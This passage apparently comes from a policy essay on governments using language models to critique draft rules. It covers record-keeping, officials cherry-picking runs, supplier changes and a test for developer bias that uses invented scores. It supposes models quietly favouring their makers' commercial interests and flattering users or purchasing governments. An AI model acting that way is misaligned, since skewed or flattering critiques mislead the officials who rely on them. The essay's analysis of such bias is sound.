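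Officials also need to know who is responsible for a judgment that a model helped to make. Dennen and Chernbumroong point out that an official who puts an AI summary into a ministerial submission does so under their own name. Their department's tool therefore labels AI-written text and cites the page of the source document. DSIT's *Consult* classifies the Consult tool as an analytical aid and says that analysts must do further work on its results. In the evaluations, Consult's application kept the tool's original answer alongside the reviewer's corrections, so anyone can see what the reviewer changed.

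A record for a model critic would need to cover more, because officials reject most of its objections. It should include the prompt, the model version, every objection and, for each one dismissed, who dismissed it and why. If inspectors under the compute agreement later miss a secret data centre, investigators could check whether a model had raised the problem and why an official dismissed it. Personnel decisions need such records too. In June 2025 the State Department planned to use StateChat to help pick members of its promotion panels, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). An officer who is passed over may reasonably want to know who approved the panel.

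### Objections made to order

An official who has already decided to reject a plan can get reasons from a model, even without an openly biased prompt. If a model calls the plan unworkable in 20 per cent of runs, there is an 89 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in ten runs. By filing only that run, the official can make a political decision look like the result of independent analysis. An official who wants the plan approved can do the same with the most favourable run.

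Officials could always choose a consultant who was likely to agree with them, but a consultant takes weeks, costs money and may refuse. A model responds in minutes, and officials can discard runs without telling anyone. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard doesn't address this, because its entries describe why a public body uses a tool, who is responsible for it and how it works, but not what happened each time the body used it.

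The remedy is to write down the prompt and the number of runs before starting, and to keep every result. Someone who doesn't favour the expected outcome should also choose at least one of the prompts. These precautions matter more if models take over several stages of the work. ProPublica reports that Justin Ubert, a US transport official, predicted that people would eventually be left to oversee "AI-to-AI interactions". If one model drafts a rule, another criticises it and a third answers the criticism, the result could be a complete file of objections and replies that no official has thought about.

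### When the critic's maker has a stake

When a language model criticises a plan to regulate AI companies, the plan could cost the model's developer a great deal of money. This can affect the criticism even if the developer never instructs the model to oppose regulation. The developer's staff write the guidelines for post-training and decide which answers to reward, and they may share assumptions about which rules are reasonable. The training text also includes arguments that companies have published about proposed laws. The model is therefore likely to exaggerate the cost of compliance and fail to mention loopholes that would help the developer. The omissions are harder to detect, because a drafter can check only the objections that the model raises.

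If a model is biased towards its maker's interests, it could favour regulation as easily as oppose it, because AI companies do not all want the same rules. A company may welcome a requirement that its smaller competitors can't afford. OpenAI wrote one of the five governance proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examined. Training on human preferences may also pull a model towards the user's opinion more strongly than towards its maker's.

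The existing evidence on whether models favour their makers is only indirect. In the DOCKET study of US rulemaking, models agreed much more with government commenters than with labour unions. This shows that criticism can favour some groups without any instruction to do so, but not that models favour their makers. Research funding raises a related concern, since the supporters listed by CSIS's *Futures Lab* include Meta and Scale AI. But Meta's Llama was among the more aggressive models in the foreign policy benchmark the lab produced with Scale AI, which is some evidence that the lab didn't favour a funder in that case.

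A drafter can test whether models favour their own developers. Suppose one version of a clause requires outside audits of developer X, and another requires them of developer Y. A model from each company criticises both versions several times and scores the severity of its objections from 0 to 10. The averages below are invented.

| Critic | Clause applies to X | Clause applies to Y |
|---|---|---|
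| Model made by X | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Model made by Y | 5.2 | 5.4 |

X's model objects 1.0 point more strongly when the clause applies to X than when it applies to Y. Part of that gap may be justified, for example if X is harder to audit. Y's model objects 0.2 points less strongly when the clause applies to X. If both models favour their makers equally, the real difference between the companies is the average of 1.0 and −0.2, or 0.4 points, and each model adds 0.6 points to its objection when the clause applies to its maker.

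This test would miss a bias that all developers share, such as a preference for voluntary standards over inspections. Adding a third company's model doesn't help, because that company would also be regulated. Running an open model on the government's own machines protects the draft but doesn't change how the developer trained the model. The drafter needs objections from people who have no financial stake in AI companies, written before they read the model's list. If these people repeatedly find loopholes that benefit developers and that the models missed, the drafter has good reason to suspect a shared bias.

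A supplier may also want to please the government that buys its model, so a ministry should be as cautious about the model's praise for the ministry's plan as about its criticism of rules on the supplier.

### When the supplier changes

In 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, President Trump directed agencies to cancel their Anthropic contracts. Nextgov reported that the State Department then replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its chatbot, StateChat. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, the change moved the date of the chatbot's training data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Staff who had built customised assistants on Claude also had to move them to another approved model.

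The department kept its chatbot, so the disruption was limited. But the lost year of training data matters when a model is used to critique AI policy. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so a model with data only up to May 2024 could treat the bill as a live proposal unless the user corrected it. Switching models also makes old and new criticism hard to compare. If a revised plan receives fewer objections after the switch, the plan may have improved or the new model may be less thorough.

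Governments can lose a tool for reasons other than a political dispute. Redbox had 5,330 users at its peak, but the UK government stopped developing it after technology companies began to include similar assistants in software that departments already used. The Department for Business and Trade could continue with its own version because it had the code. The transport department's consultation tool runs on Gemini, according to Google, so a change to that model could alter the tool's results even if the department changed nothing.

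Redbox gave officials access to several models in one place, which made it easier to replace one of them. A department that relies on a model as a critic can keep a private set of old drafts with known faults and test any replacement on them before using it. It should do this even when the replacement is newer, since newer models did not always find more of the errors planted in scientific papers.
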